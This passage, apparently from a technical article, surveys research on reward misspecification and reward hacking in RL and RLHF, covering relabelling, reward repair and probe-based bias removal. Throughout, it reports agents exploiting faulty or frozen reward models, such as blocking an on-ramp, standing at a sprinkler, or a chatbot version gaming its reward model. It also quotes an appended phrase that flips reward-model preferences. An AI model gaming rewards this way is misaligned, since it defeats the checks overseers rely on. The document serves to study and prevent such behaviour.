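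Of the submitted rewards, 53% were invalid, meaning that in at least one layout the best policy under the reward was not the best way to play the game. Many of these rewards failed only in the harder layouts. The share of valid rewards was 83% when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Each number looks reasonable, but the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, because that earns 0.3 at every step and walking to the food risks becoming thirsty on the way. Most participants (83%) chose their numbers this way, by ranking how good each state seemed, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

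The participants also tended to fit their rewards to one algorithm. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, and used three standard algorithms to retest every reward they had tried. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a discarded reward did much better than the final choice with at least one algorithm. This is a loose test of overfitting, since the final choice might still have done better with the other two. A separate computer experiment gives stronger evidence. It ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned the game from them, then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked them again. The correlations between the rankings were only 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

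All but one of the participants were students, and they wrote rewards from scratch for a single toy game. A designer who adds a length penalty changes one part of a reward that mostly works, so 53% is a poor estimate of how often patches fail. But the game's reward needed only four numbers and had a known right answer, and rewards for chatbots are much harder to get right. The gap between easy and hard layouts also fits the argument in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) that designers write rewards with particular situations in mind and the system is then used in different ones.

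### How training makes a reward model out of date

Learned rewards have the same problem with new situations, because training moves the policy's outputs away from the labelled ones on which the reward model is accurate. Researchers call this distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it later handles.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting policy's answers contains an invented citation, and the reward model scores such answers 5 points higher than the rest. If judges label 1,000 answers, they will see about one example, which is too few to correct the score. Training then multiplies the odds of an invented citation by exp(5/β), according to the exact solution given earlier. With β at 1, the share of such answers rises from 0.1% to 13%. With β at 0.5, it rises to 96%, so the same reward model now gives the wrong score to nearly every answer it sees.

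On-policy feedback covers the new outputs a policy produces as training changes it. If the designers sample another 1,000 answers after training with β at 1, about 129 will contain an invented citation. Judges will mark these down, the retrained reward model will score them lower, and the next round of training will make them rare again. But that round will also make another overrated kind of answer more common, so the designers need to keep sampling.

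In effect, training searches for the answers that the reward model overrates most and makes them common enough for judges to notice. But answers that the reward model underrates become rarer, so judges seldom get the chance to correct their scores. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out that if a policy gives the best answer a tiny probability, sampling from that policy may never produce it.

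### Early experiments with and without fresh labels

Christiano and colleagues were among the first to test this with neural networks. They normally collected comparisons between clips throughout training, but in one experiment they collected all of them at the start. The labels came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so human error couldn't explain the results. The policies did badly. In the video game Pong, the reward model learned only part of the game from the early clips, and some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they kept the same rally going forever.

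In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games with up to 6,800 labels per game, most of them collected as the agents learned. They then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. No new agent did significantly better than the original ones, even though a finished reward model should have made the games easier to learn. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents exploited loopholes in the reward model, and their predicted reward rose sharply while their game scores fell far below those of the original agents.

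The same labels had been good enough to train the first agent, probably because judges had corrected each loophole as that agent found it. A new agent starts from a different point and finds different loopholes. Feedback that is on-policy for one agent may therefore be out of date for the next, even when both learn the same task. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only when they froze the feedback. With fresh labels, an agent's performance sometimes dropped as its predicted reward rose, but later recovered.

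Freezing a reward model isn't always harmful. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), agents trained well on a frozen reward model if its early data had captured the true reward, but hacked the reward in an environment where it hadn't. New data would have made things worse in that set-up, because the labels would have come from the faulty reward. New labels are only useful if they come from a more accurate source than the reward being corrected.

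Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied regular retraining to chatbots at Anthropic. They had found that their reward models were less reliable at high scores, where data was scarce. So they had crowdworkers compare answers from their best policies, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. They typically repeated this every week, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers more alike, so they deployed several versions at once to keep the data varied.

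To check that the benefit didn't come just from having more data, they trained two policies on datasets of the same size. One used about 44,000 comparisons of answers from early models. The other replaced two-thirds of these with comparisons of better answers, and half of these new comparisons used answers from policies trained in earlier rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Predicting people's choices also became harder as the answers improved. The final reward model predicted them correctly 74% of the time for the early models' answers, but only 67% for the latest policies' answers.

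### Gains from repeated retraining

Companies have since made this routine. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes updating preference data and reward models in production as an ongoing process, rarely a single pass. Research code is often simpler, and *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) says most implementations still collect data only once.

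In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured how much each round of new feedback helps. They trained a small language model for four rounds, using a larger reward model in place of human judges, and collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions per round. In the first round, the true score eventually collapsed below zero as the policy moved away from its starting point, but by the fourth it stayed positive even when the policy had moved just as far. Most of the methods they tried gained little after the third round, and the policy could still exploit the reward model slightly after the fourth.

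Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best. Reward models trained only on the latest round's comparisons also prevented the collapse, so fresh comparisons help even without a larger dataset. Restarting from the original policy each round was safest. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had exploited a bad reward model, even after a better one had replaced it. Designers who repair a reward model, whatever method they use, may therefore also have to retrain the policy from an earlier version.

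Retraining more often should help, because the labels then stay closer to the current policy. At Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared four schedules on a 9-billion-parameter model:

- The offline version collected every label from the starting policy.
- The periodic version rebuilt the reward model and the policy after every 25,600 labels.
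- The online version adjusted both after every 64 labels.
- The most elaborate version was also online, but it asked for labels on the pairs where 100 small reward networks disagreed most.

All three alternatives clearly beat the offline version. The last needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match what offline training achieved with 200,000. This tenfold reduction comes from fresh labels and a better choice of pairs. The paper also projects a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, but this extrapolates well beyond the data. A simulator built on a larger model supplied the labels and judged the final policies. The experiment therefore measures how fast a policy can learn the simulator's preferences, and people's preferences may be harder to learn.

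Fresh labels alone didn't make training stable. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed, and Asghari and colleagues had to add a small positive constant to each training signal to prevent this.

The best evidence from real users comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, annotators compared replies in recent conversations, and the developers retrained the reward models and then the policy. The annotators' questions changed as new failures appeared, but always covered needless refusals and stock phrases. In week-long randomised tests, seven of the eight versions released after launch increased user engagement. Version 14 was among the most successful, so the gains didn't fade after a few rounds as they had in the simulation.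 There is probably more to correct in each round when a product keeps gaining features and users.

Version 12 was the exception. People used it about as often as its predecessor, but the amount they used it fell by 2.9%. Its win rate, the share of comparisons in which the reward model scored its reply higher, was 70.7% on prompts from ordinary users, whose conversations had supplied much of the reward model's training data. Successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65% on these prompts. On prompts from internal testers, version 12's win rate was only 43.7%. The policy had exploited the reward model within a single round, despite the fresh labels. The developers now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning, and engagement rose again in the next three versions.

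Each version also changed other parts of the training, so we can't attribute all the gains to new feedback. Engagement is a questionable target, and new data can also have side effects, particularly when it includes user ratings.

### Costs and disagreements

Labels were cheap in the early experiments. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, against $25 for computing. Their contractors needed only three to five seconds to compare two clips, but comparing long answers about medicine or software takes much longer and may require an expert. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, calls repeated retraining effective but expensive and slow. OpenAI's rules, by comparison, needed only 518 labelled replies. But each patch corrects one fault, while a batch of labels can correct several at once, including some that nobody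 has identified.

People also disagree about which answer is better. Random disagreement mainly increases the number of labels designers need. In Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments, every 100 human labels were often about as useful as 60 simulated ones, so error and inconsistency raised the number needed by roughly two-thirds.

Mistakes that annotators share do more damage. Ibarz and colleagues found that their annotators, meaning to encourage exploration, preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The reward model learned to give high reward to the behaviour itself, and agents got stuck repeating it. Booth's experts made much the same error when they rated each state by how good it looked.

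### Relabelling only the likely errors

When a dataset is mostly right, relabelling all of it wastes money. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents a way to find the labels most worth checking. GPT-4o first labels every pair of answers, and a reward model learns from those labels. For each pair, the researchers then subtract the reward model's score for the rejected answer from its score for the chosen one. A large positive gap means the label fits the general pattern, so it is probably right. A small or negative gap means the reward model couldn't fit the label, often because GPT-4o got it wrong.

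The method automatically reverses the labels with the most negative gaps and sends the next most doubtful pairs to people. The researchers train the next reward model on the human labels, repeated several times to give them more weight, and on the machine labels that look reliable. They leave out many of the uncertain machine labels. They then repeat the process with the new reward model.

Xu and colleagues tested this on two public datasets, one of chatbot conversations (HH-RLHF) and one of Reddit summaries (TL;DR). Human labels for 6% of the conversations raised the accuracy of the preference judgements from 74.7% to 89.6%. Labels for 7% of the summaries raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. These accuracies are surprisingly high, given that Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with the researchers on only 77% of summary comparisons. They probably depend on how the test labels were chosen,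 so comparisons between methods are more informative than the accuracies themselves.

The researchers also trained policies on the labels. The table gives the percentage of these policies' answers that a judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred to the starting policy's.

| Source of the labels | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs relabelled by people | 52.5 | 59.8 |
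| GPT-4o, with likely errors relabelled by people | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| People only | 55.7 | 60.2 |

Targeted relabelling beat full human labelling by two percentage points, although its human labels came from the same datasets. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the removal of noisy labels. Because the lead is small and the judge was another language model, it is safer to say that the two performed about equally well.

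How the method used the human labels mattered as much as which pairs it chose. After five rounds without any human labels, accuracy had barely moved from about 75%. With human labels but without the extra weight or the removal of doubtful pairs, it reached only about 76% on both datasets. The full method reached 87.7% and 83.7% with the same number of human labels. A few hundred corrections can easily have little effect when thousands of wrong labels remain.

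Earlier attempts to choose pairs selectively had mixed results. Christiano and colleagues selected pairs on which several reward models disagreed, and on some tasks this did worse than choosing at random. Ibarz and colleagues dropped the idea because it slowed training and didn't help. Asghari and colleagues succeeded with a similar approach, which suggests that its success depends on how well the system estimates its own uncertainty.

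Xu and colleagues' method can also miss errors that are widespread in the data. It finds labels that conflict with the general pattern, so it works best when errors are scattered. If most of the labels favour longer answers, the reward model will fit them easily and their gaps will be large and positive. People do check a sample of the most confident labels, but the sample is under 0.1% of the data and is meant to catch gross misunderstandings. A widespread preference for length could pass that check, and the method would then treat the biased labels as safe.

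## The case for keeping a written reward and learning its corrections

Xu and colleagues saved money by sending people only the labels that were probably wrong. Designers can similarly keep a reward they wrote by hand, use comparisons to find where it goes wrong, and learn a correction there. They usually got much of the reward right, so learning a replacement from comparisons would use thousands of labels on things they already knew. Editing it by hand is difficult too, since Booth's participants showed that even experts struggle to see which part of a reward will make the policy learn the wrong behavior.

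The fullest version of this idea is Preference-Based Reward Repair, which Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill describe in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. In one of their examples, a policy controls autonomous cars where an on-ramp joins a motorway. The written reward is the average speed of all vehicles. The policy learns to block the ramp with its cars, so nobody can merge and the traffic already on the motorway runs at full speed. Average speed is a sensible reward most of the time, and a lower score for blocking the ramp might be enough to fix the reward.

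### How the repair works

The repaired reward is the written one plus a correction term g:

r_repaired(s, a, s′) = r_written(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

Here s is the current situation, a is the action and s′ is the situation that follows. The formula can express any true reward. The hope is that g is easier to learn than a whole reward because it can stay close to zero in most situations.

In each round, the designers train a policy on the current reward, then sample complete runs from it and from a reference policy. The reference policy can be any policy that behaves tolerably, such as one that imitates current practice. Judges compare each run of the trained policy with each run of the reference policy, and the designers refit g to all the comparisons so far. The reference runs provide contrast, because the trained policy's runs might all contain a blocked ramp. If judges compared those runs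 only with one another, the designers would learn little about whether blocking the ramp is bad.

A comparison can be fitted by raising the score of the preferred run or by lowering the score of the other one, and the usual Bradley-Terry loss does both. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add two penalties to control which happens. They first separate the pairs that the original written reward ranks as the judge did (agreeing pairs) from the rest (disagreeing pairs). With g(run) as the total correction over a run, they minimise:

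loss = L_pref + λ₁ × [average of g(preferred)² + g(rejected)² over agreeing pairs] + λ₂ × [average of g(preferred)² over disagreeing pairs]

L_pref is the Bradley-Terry loss on the repaired scores. The first penalty discourages any change to the scores of runs that the written reward already ranks correctly. When the ranking was wrong, the second penalty discourages raising the preferred run's score but not lowering the rejected run's. The reasoning is that reward hacking mostly comes from rewards that are too high for some behaviour, for instance when small rewards add up because an agent repeats an action forever.

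### An example with two runs

Suppose a run that blocks the ramp scores 4 under the written reward, and a run of ordinary driving from the reference policy scores 1. A judge prefers the ordinary run. To put it one point ahead, g has to shift the difference by four points. It can raise the ordinary run's score by 2 and lower the blocking run's by 2, which makes them 3 and 2, or it can lower only the blocking run's score by 4, which makes them 1 and 0. L_pref is 0.31 either way. The second penalty is 4λ₂ if g changes both scores and zero if it changes only the blocking run's, so the method lowers the blocking run's score and leaves the ordinary run's unchanged.

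The choice affects what the policy does next, as two further runs that no judge has seen yet make clear.

| Run | Written reward | True value | Raise one, lower the other | Lower the bad run only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the ramp | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Ordinary driving | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Merging carefully | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Slowing early to let others in | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the correction raises ordinary driving to 3, the next policy will copy the reference policy. If it only lowers the blocking run, the next policy will try careful merging, which then has the highest score and is better than anything the judges have seen. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that in a simple case of this kind, one comparison is enough to find the best option. With n options, picking pairs at random would take n/2 comparisons on average just to include the overrated option.

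The last row shows a weakness. The method finds behaviour that the written reward scores too high, but it can miss behaviour that the reward scores too low. Once the policy merges carefully, judges prefer it to ordinary driving, and the written reward also scores it higher. That leaves nothing to correct, so the policy never learns that slowing early is better still. The paper's appendix includes a small case that fails in the same way.

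### Why the penalties fade

Both penalties rely on guesses that may be false. The written reward might be too harsh instead of too generous, and it might rank a pair correctly but get the size of the gap wrong. So the researchers set λ₁ and λ₂ to 10 divided by the number of agreeing pairs, which weakens the penalties as labels accumulate.

When the written reward and the judges agree on a pair and the preferred run leads by one point, the Bradley-Terry loss alone would widen that lead without limit. With λ₁ at 10, the best fit widens it only to 1.03. With λ₁ at 0.1, its value after 100 agreeing pairs, the same calculation for one pair gives 2.1. The written reward therefore has the most influence early on, and the judges' preferences matter more later. Because the weights depend on agreement, however, a written reward that ranks nearly every pair wrongly would keep its protection the longest.

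### What the theorems cover

The paper's main theorem is about regret, the total amount by which the policies used for comparisons fall short of the best possible policy. Over T rounds, regret grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. This matches the rate proved for an earlier method that starts without a written reward. The theorem therefore guarantees that repair learns at a respectable rate, but not that it needs fewer labels than starting from scratch.

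The theorem assumes that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the true value of a run is a weighted sum of known features. It also applies to a more cautious algorithm than the one in the main experiments. The cautious version keeps a list of every policy that could still be the best. It compares the current policy with the reference policy only if that is about as informative as the most informative comparison on the list, and otherwise uses the latter. The list is intractable to compute for neural-network rewards, so the researchers left this check out of their main experiments. They ran the full algorithm in three tiny random environments with 729 possible policies each. Regret grew more slowly than √T, but they had to make the theorem's confidence margin much narrower to get useful behaviour. The support for the two penalties is also experimental rather than theoretical.

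A second theorem covers the version without the check. Once the policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The current policy is optimal under the repaired reward, so its runs score at least as high under that reward as the reference policy's. Judges have compared all these runs, and the repaired reward matches every choice they made, so they must also consider the current policy's runs at least as good. The theorem assumes that judges never make mistakes and that they assess a run by how far its actions fell short of the best available ones. The guarantee is also weak if the reference policy is poor.

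### Tests on four faulty rewards

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four tasks from earlier research on reward hacking.

| Task | Fault in the written reward | What the policy learns to do | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting COVID-19 restrictions | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of health | 1,521 |
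| Merging traffic | Rewards average speed | Blocks the on-ramp | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes on a small grid | Pays the agent for standing at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | Stays at the sprinkler | 361 |

All four tasks ran in simulators, and a program made the comparisons using the true reward, with some random error. In three of them, the reference policies imitated real governments' lockdown decisions, a standard insulin controller and a model of human driving. In the tomato task, the reference policy watered only some of the tomatoes.

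The researchers compared repair with learning a reward from scratch, learning a correction with the ordinary loss, and optimising the written reward with no new labels. They ran the first two both with and without a constraint that kept the policy close to the reference policy, and the third with the constraint. They reported returns on a scale where 0 is the reference policy and 1 is a policy trained on the true reward. Repair beat the reference policy on all four tasks and got close to 1. After two rounds, it was well ahead of every alternative on three tasks and level with learning from scratch on traffic. The main results used three random seeds. When the researchers reran the comparisons with nine, repair was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round on every task except traffic, and no alternative was significantly better than repair once labelling had begun.

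The number of labels is relatively small but still substantial. Two rounds took 722 comparisons in the traffic task and 12,482 in the lockdown task, where each comparison involves two complete simulated epidemics. The researchers say collecting this many from human experts would have been prohibitively expensive.

The tomato task shows why the alternatives struggled. After 1,800 comparisons, the reward learned from scratch rewarded the agent for being in any square with a tomato, because runs that visited more of those squares had always won their comparisons. The agent stood on one tomato and collected the reward repeatedly. When the researchers learned a correction by comparing the trained policy's runs only with one another, the agent kept heading for the sprinkler. Some runs passed more tomatoes on the way and won, so the correction raised the value of those tomatoes. The agent never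 explored the top half of the grid.

The choice of comparisons and the choice of loss both matter. With the ordinary loss instead of the three-part one, repair was less stable and reached lower returns on all four tasks. The correction raised the value of whatever the reference policy did, as in the table of runs above. The three-part loss also improved the other correction methods, but they then matched repair only on the traffic task. Removing either penalty made no difference on the traffic and tomato tasks, while the lockdown task depended more on the first penalty and the insulin task on the second.

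### How good the starting reward and reference policy must be

The reference policy was easy to supply, since the results barely changed when the researchers replaced it with a randomly initialised network. A random policy still gives judges something different to compare, but the theorem's guarantee of doing at least as well as the reference policy then means little.

The written reward matters more. Repair still worked when that reward was too harsh, even when it penalised the agent for visiting a third of the tomatoes, but it needed more comparisons. When the starting reward was a random neural network with no information about the task, repair failed to reach a good policy on the tomato grid, and the researchers recommend learning from scratch in such cases. They don't test how much information is enough. Label quality matters too. Doubling the simulated judge's noise setting reduced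 performance on the same grid. At the higher setting, the judge was right only 75% of the time on pairs it had previously labelled correctly 90% of the time.

New policies trained on the finished rewards usually did well, even when training ran longer than it had during the repair. But performance on the insulin task eventually fell, so its reward was reliable only for about as much training as the repair used.

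All of the methods may do worse in practice than they did here, because the researchers chose learning rates and network sizes using comparisons that included runs from a policy trained on the true reward, which a real designer wouldn't have. They tuned the networks that learned from scratch in the same way, so the ranking of methods is probably fair.

### Corrections in robotics

*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) also adds a learned correction to an existing reward, using the ordinary loss and no reference policy. The correction is limited to between −1 and 1 at each step, and the network that produces it also takes the existing reward as an input. The existing reward can be a rough formula (such as the distance from a robot's hand to a button), code written by GPT-5, or a reward learned from demonstrations.

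On two simulated tasks, rough formulas alone gave success rates of at most 60%, and adding the correction raised them to 100%. The starting reward also reduced the harm from wrong labels. On the button task, with 10% of the labels wrong, ordinary preference learning succeeded 16% of the time and the corrected formula 99%. With 15% wrong, the figures were 2% and 46%. When five volunteers made 400 comparisons on a window-opening task, learning was again faster with the corrected reward. However, the volunteers could see each clip's total reward, so their choices weren't entirely independent of it.

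Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran this method on their four tasks, and it did badly, repeatedly sending the agent to the sprinkler. They suspect that it works in robotics because the starting rewards there already bring the robot closer to its goal. That can't be the whole explanation, because Cao and colleagues also reversed the sign of a starting reward, which should have driven the robot away from its goal, and still reached 100%. The network received the reversed reward as an input and learned to treat low values as good. The number of errors in a reward may therefore matter less than whether the policy keeps producing runs that reveal them.

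In both papers the starting reward stays fixed. *CoRe* (2026) also uses preferences to choose that reward. A language model proposes several reward formulas, the method keeps the one that agrees best with the preference labels, and a second network learns a correction from images. The formula can be incomplete because the network can supply what it leaves out.

### Asking users to explain what went wrong

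Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, present ITERS, a method that corrects a written reward using people's explanations of why behaviour is bad. During training, ITERS shows a user the runs that score best under the current reward. The user marks a stretch of bad behaviour and identifies the feature, actions or rule that makes it bad. The program then generates 10,000 variations that keep what the user identified and randomise the rest. A neural network learns from these variations to predict how often the user has marked similar behaviour. ITERS multiplies this prediction by a constant λ and applies the result as a penalty on top of the written reward.

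Learning the correction took very few labels in simple tasks. An agent on a grid had learned to turn on the spot because its reward penalized steps forward but not turns. Correcting this took an average of three marked runs. An inventory task, in which the reward left out delivery costs, needed about four. A driving task, in which the agent changed lanes too often, needed 123 because a car can weave through traffic in many different ways. The users were also simulated here.

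Much of the correction in ITERS comes from the explanations, which are close to direct edits. In the inventory task, the simulated user objected to more than five orders in a week and stated this as a rule that a computer could check. A designer who could state that rule could have added it to the reward directly. The size of the penalty, set by λ, also still needed tuning by hand. On the grid, a λ of 0.1 worked best and 0.2 was slower, probably because the larger penalty also discouraged good actions. The driving task needed a λ of 2. ITERS is most useful when a user can identify the relevant feature but can't say how much of it is too much.

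### Treating the written reward as evidence

All of these methods wait for the policy to misbehave and then correct the reward. In inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try to work out beforehand where the written reward is unreliable. They treat it as evidence about what the designers want, which depends on the environment they had in mind. Their model of the designer is:

P(written reward | true reward, training environment) ∝ exp(β × V)

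V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and β is how competent we assume the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava. The true reward might ignore lava or give it −10. The training map has no lava, so both possibilities would have led to the same behaviour there, and the written reward doesn't favour one over the other. The robot plans for the worst of the rewards that remain plausible, so it goes round the lava. In the experiments, it avoided lava far more often than a robot that took the written reward literally, even when the sensors had no category for lava.

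This needs no new labels, but a robot that avoids everything its designer didn't consider will also avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features and that the designer's mistakes follow a simple random pattern. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the uncertainty to be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer next. A system that combined the two approaches would use inverse reward design to find situations where the written reward is doubtful, and comparisons to determine the correct reward there. The same reasoning can also be used to infer a general rule from several patches.

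### When the starting reward is itself learned

Companies that train chatbots usually start with a learned reward model rather than a written formula. OpenAI's rule-based rewards add a written part to a model of this kind. Repairing the model with comparisons would add a second learned part instead. The formula for the repaired reward still applies, because it doesn't depend on where the starting scores came from. The repair also needs a reference policy, which developers already have for the KL penalty.

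The closest test comes from robotics. When Cao and colleagues learned a reward from demonstrations and then fine-tuned it on preferences, success on the button task stalled at 20%. When they froze the same reward and learned a correction to it, success reached 100%. This is encouraging, but they attribute the stall partly to the switch from one training objective to another. A language reward model normally learns from comparisons to begin with, so retraining it on more comparisons avoids that switch, and freezing it may help less. The learned starting reward was also less robust to label errors than the written ones. With 10% of labels wrong, correcting it gave 47% success, about half the rate for the hand-written formula.

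Language models provide some evidence too. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes reward models that reverse their preference when someone adds "This response is helpful and safe for general users" to the worse answer. One of its remedies keeps the reward model frozen and learns an adjustment to its score from features of its internal activations. This substantially reduced wrong preferences on tests of harmlessness and factual accuracy, with little harm to ordinary performance. So a small correction can improve a frozen language reward model's rankings, which is a necessary step towards training a better policy but not the same as training one.

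The penalty on agreeing pairs is the part least likely to carry over to a learned reward model. A written reward often fails because it omits something, such as the political damage from a lockdown, but is otherwise sound. A learned reward model can have a small error in every score and still rank most pairs correctly. In the earlier worked example, the reward model added 0.01 points per word, so it scored a right answer of 400 words at 6 and a wrong one of 100 words at 1. That ranking is correct, so the first penalty would protect both scores even though length inflates them. Removing the length bias means lowering the scores by 4 and 1, which incurs a penalty of 17λ₁.

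The method can also make a smaller correction. Suppose a judge prefers a right answer of 100 words, which scores 3, to a wrong one of 400 words, which scores 4. The method can lower the long wrong answer's score by 3 points and change nothing else. Both penalties are then zero, and the right answer leads by two points, as it would with the length bias removed. But a right answer of 400 words still scores 6, twice as much as a right answer of 100 words, so the policy will learn to pad its correct answers. The method would not correct this until judges saw the padded answers in a later round and marked them down.

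The fading penalties and repeated rounds would probably remove most of the bias eventually, but they would require more labels. Developers who suspect a fault that affects all the scores would do better to weaken the first penalty from the start, or to use counterfactual pairs that expose the fault directly. The full three-part loss suits a learned reward model best when the model's errors are confined to a few kinds of answer, such as those with invented citations. It is also worth considering when developers use someone else's reward model and don't have the original preference data, because they can't pool old and new comparisons, which worked best for Wolf and colleagues.

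## Whether a bias can be removed inside the reward model

Collecting new comparisons is a slow way to remove a bias that affects every score, such as a preference for long answers. Designers can instead edit the reward model's internals to remove its representation of length. They don't need to retrain the model or work out how many points each word adds. But the edit removes the bias without other damage only if the model represents length separately from the qualities it should reward.

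### Finding a direction and removing it

When a reward model processes an answer, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The scoring layer turns the last list into the reward. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, this list has 4,096 entries, so each answer is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A feature such as length often corresponds roughly to one direction in that space.

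Fein and colleagues find the direction by comparing averages. They record the activations for wordy correct answers and concise correct answers to the same maths problems, average each group and subtract the concise average from the wordy one. Scaling the difference to length 1 gives the probe p. For an answer with activations h, they then compute:

h_edited = h − α (p · h) p

The dot product p · h measures how far the answer lies along the probe. The strength α sets how much of that component to remove, and α = 1 removes all of it. The scoring layer then takes h_edited as input instead of h. To remove several biases at once, the researchers make the probes perpendicular to one another and subtract the component along each.

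Suppose the activations h are two numbers, and the scoring layer doubles the first and adds the second. Concise correct answers average (7, 1) and wordy correct answers average (10, 5). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so p is (0.6, 0.8). A typical concise correct answer has p · h = 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5. Full-strength removal subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8), or (3, 4), and leaves (4, −3), so the score falls from 15 to 5. The table gives the scores at other strengths and for other answers.

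| Answer | Activations | Original score | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | (7, 1) | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Right, long | (10, 5) | 25 | 15 | 5 | −5 |
| Wrong, long | (6, 8) | 20 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

The original reward model scores the long wrong answer above the short right one. Removing the component along the probe at full strength gives both right answers a score of 5 and the wrong one a score of 0. At strength 1.5, that component changes sign, so the reward becomes biased towards short answers.

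With a linear scoring layer, the edit subtracts α × (w · p) × (p · h) from the score, where w is the layer's list of weights. In the example w · p is 2, so the edit subtracts 2 points for each unit along the probe. The edit is therefore a penalty whose rate comes from the reward model's own weights, whereas the designers of an ordinary length penalty have to estimate the rate. But the penalty applies to everything that varies along p, so if correct answers also tend to lie further along p, the edit penalizes correctness too.

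### Length, hedging and position

Fein and colleagues tested the edit on an older reward model, built on the language model DeBERTa, and on four recent ones. They measured how often each model scored a correct answer to a maths problem above a wrong one.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer, before | After | Wordy correct answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
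| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. It scored 83.7% because it preferred longer answers, and its score fell to near chance when that preference was removed. The recent models preferred shorter answers, which the researchers attribute to training data curated to discourage length. The edit closed most of the gap in three of those four models.

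The researchers then applied the same probe, built only from maths problems, to RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models. In DeBERTa, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. In the recent models it rose, most of all in AllenAI's, from 0.369 to 0.441. This makes sense because the edit removed a penalty on length. But these models' scores already increased with length on RewardBench 2, and the correlation doesn't show how much of that increase the longer answers deserved. A probe that corrects a bias against length in maths may therefore worsen a bias towards length elsewhere.

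Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, well within the five-point loss the researchers would accept. DeBERTa and AllenAI's model each lost about two points, and the others each lost less than one.

Fein and colleagues also used the edited models to choose among answers. For each of several hundred maths questions, a small language model wrote 64 answers and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all the gain came from DeBERTa, which went from 32.8% to 36.4%, while no other model moved by more than 0.2 points. For everyday requests, they built new probes from the longest and shortest answers. A judge that adjusts for length preferred the edited version's choices for four of the five models. The exception was AllenAI's model, whose edited version won only 46% of the time. It was also the only model whose scores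 had fallen slightly with length on those requests.

An earlier method estimates the effect of length across a whole dataset and subtracts it from the finished scores. On the maths questions it lowered average accuracy to 61.2%, mainly because AllenAI's model dropped from 71.5% to 67.9%. A link between length and reward that holds across many prompts may not hold among 64 answers to the same prompt, and the probe was less affected by this.

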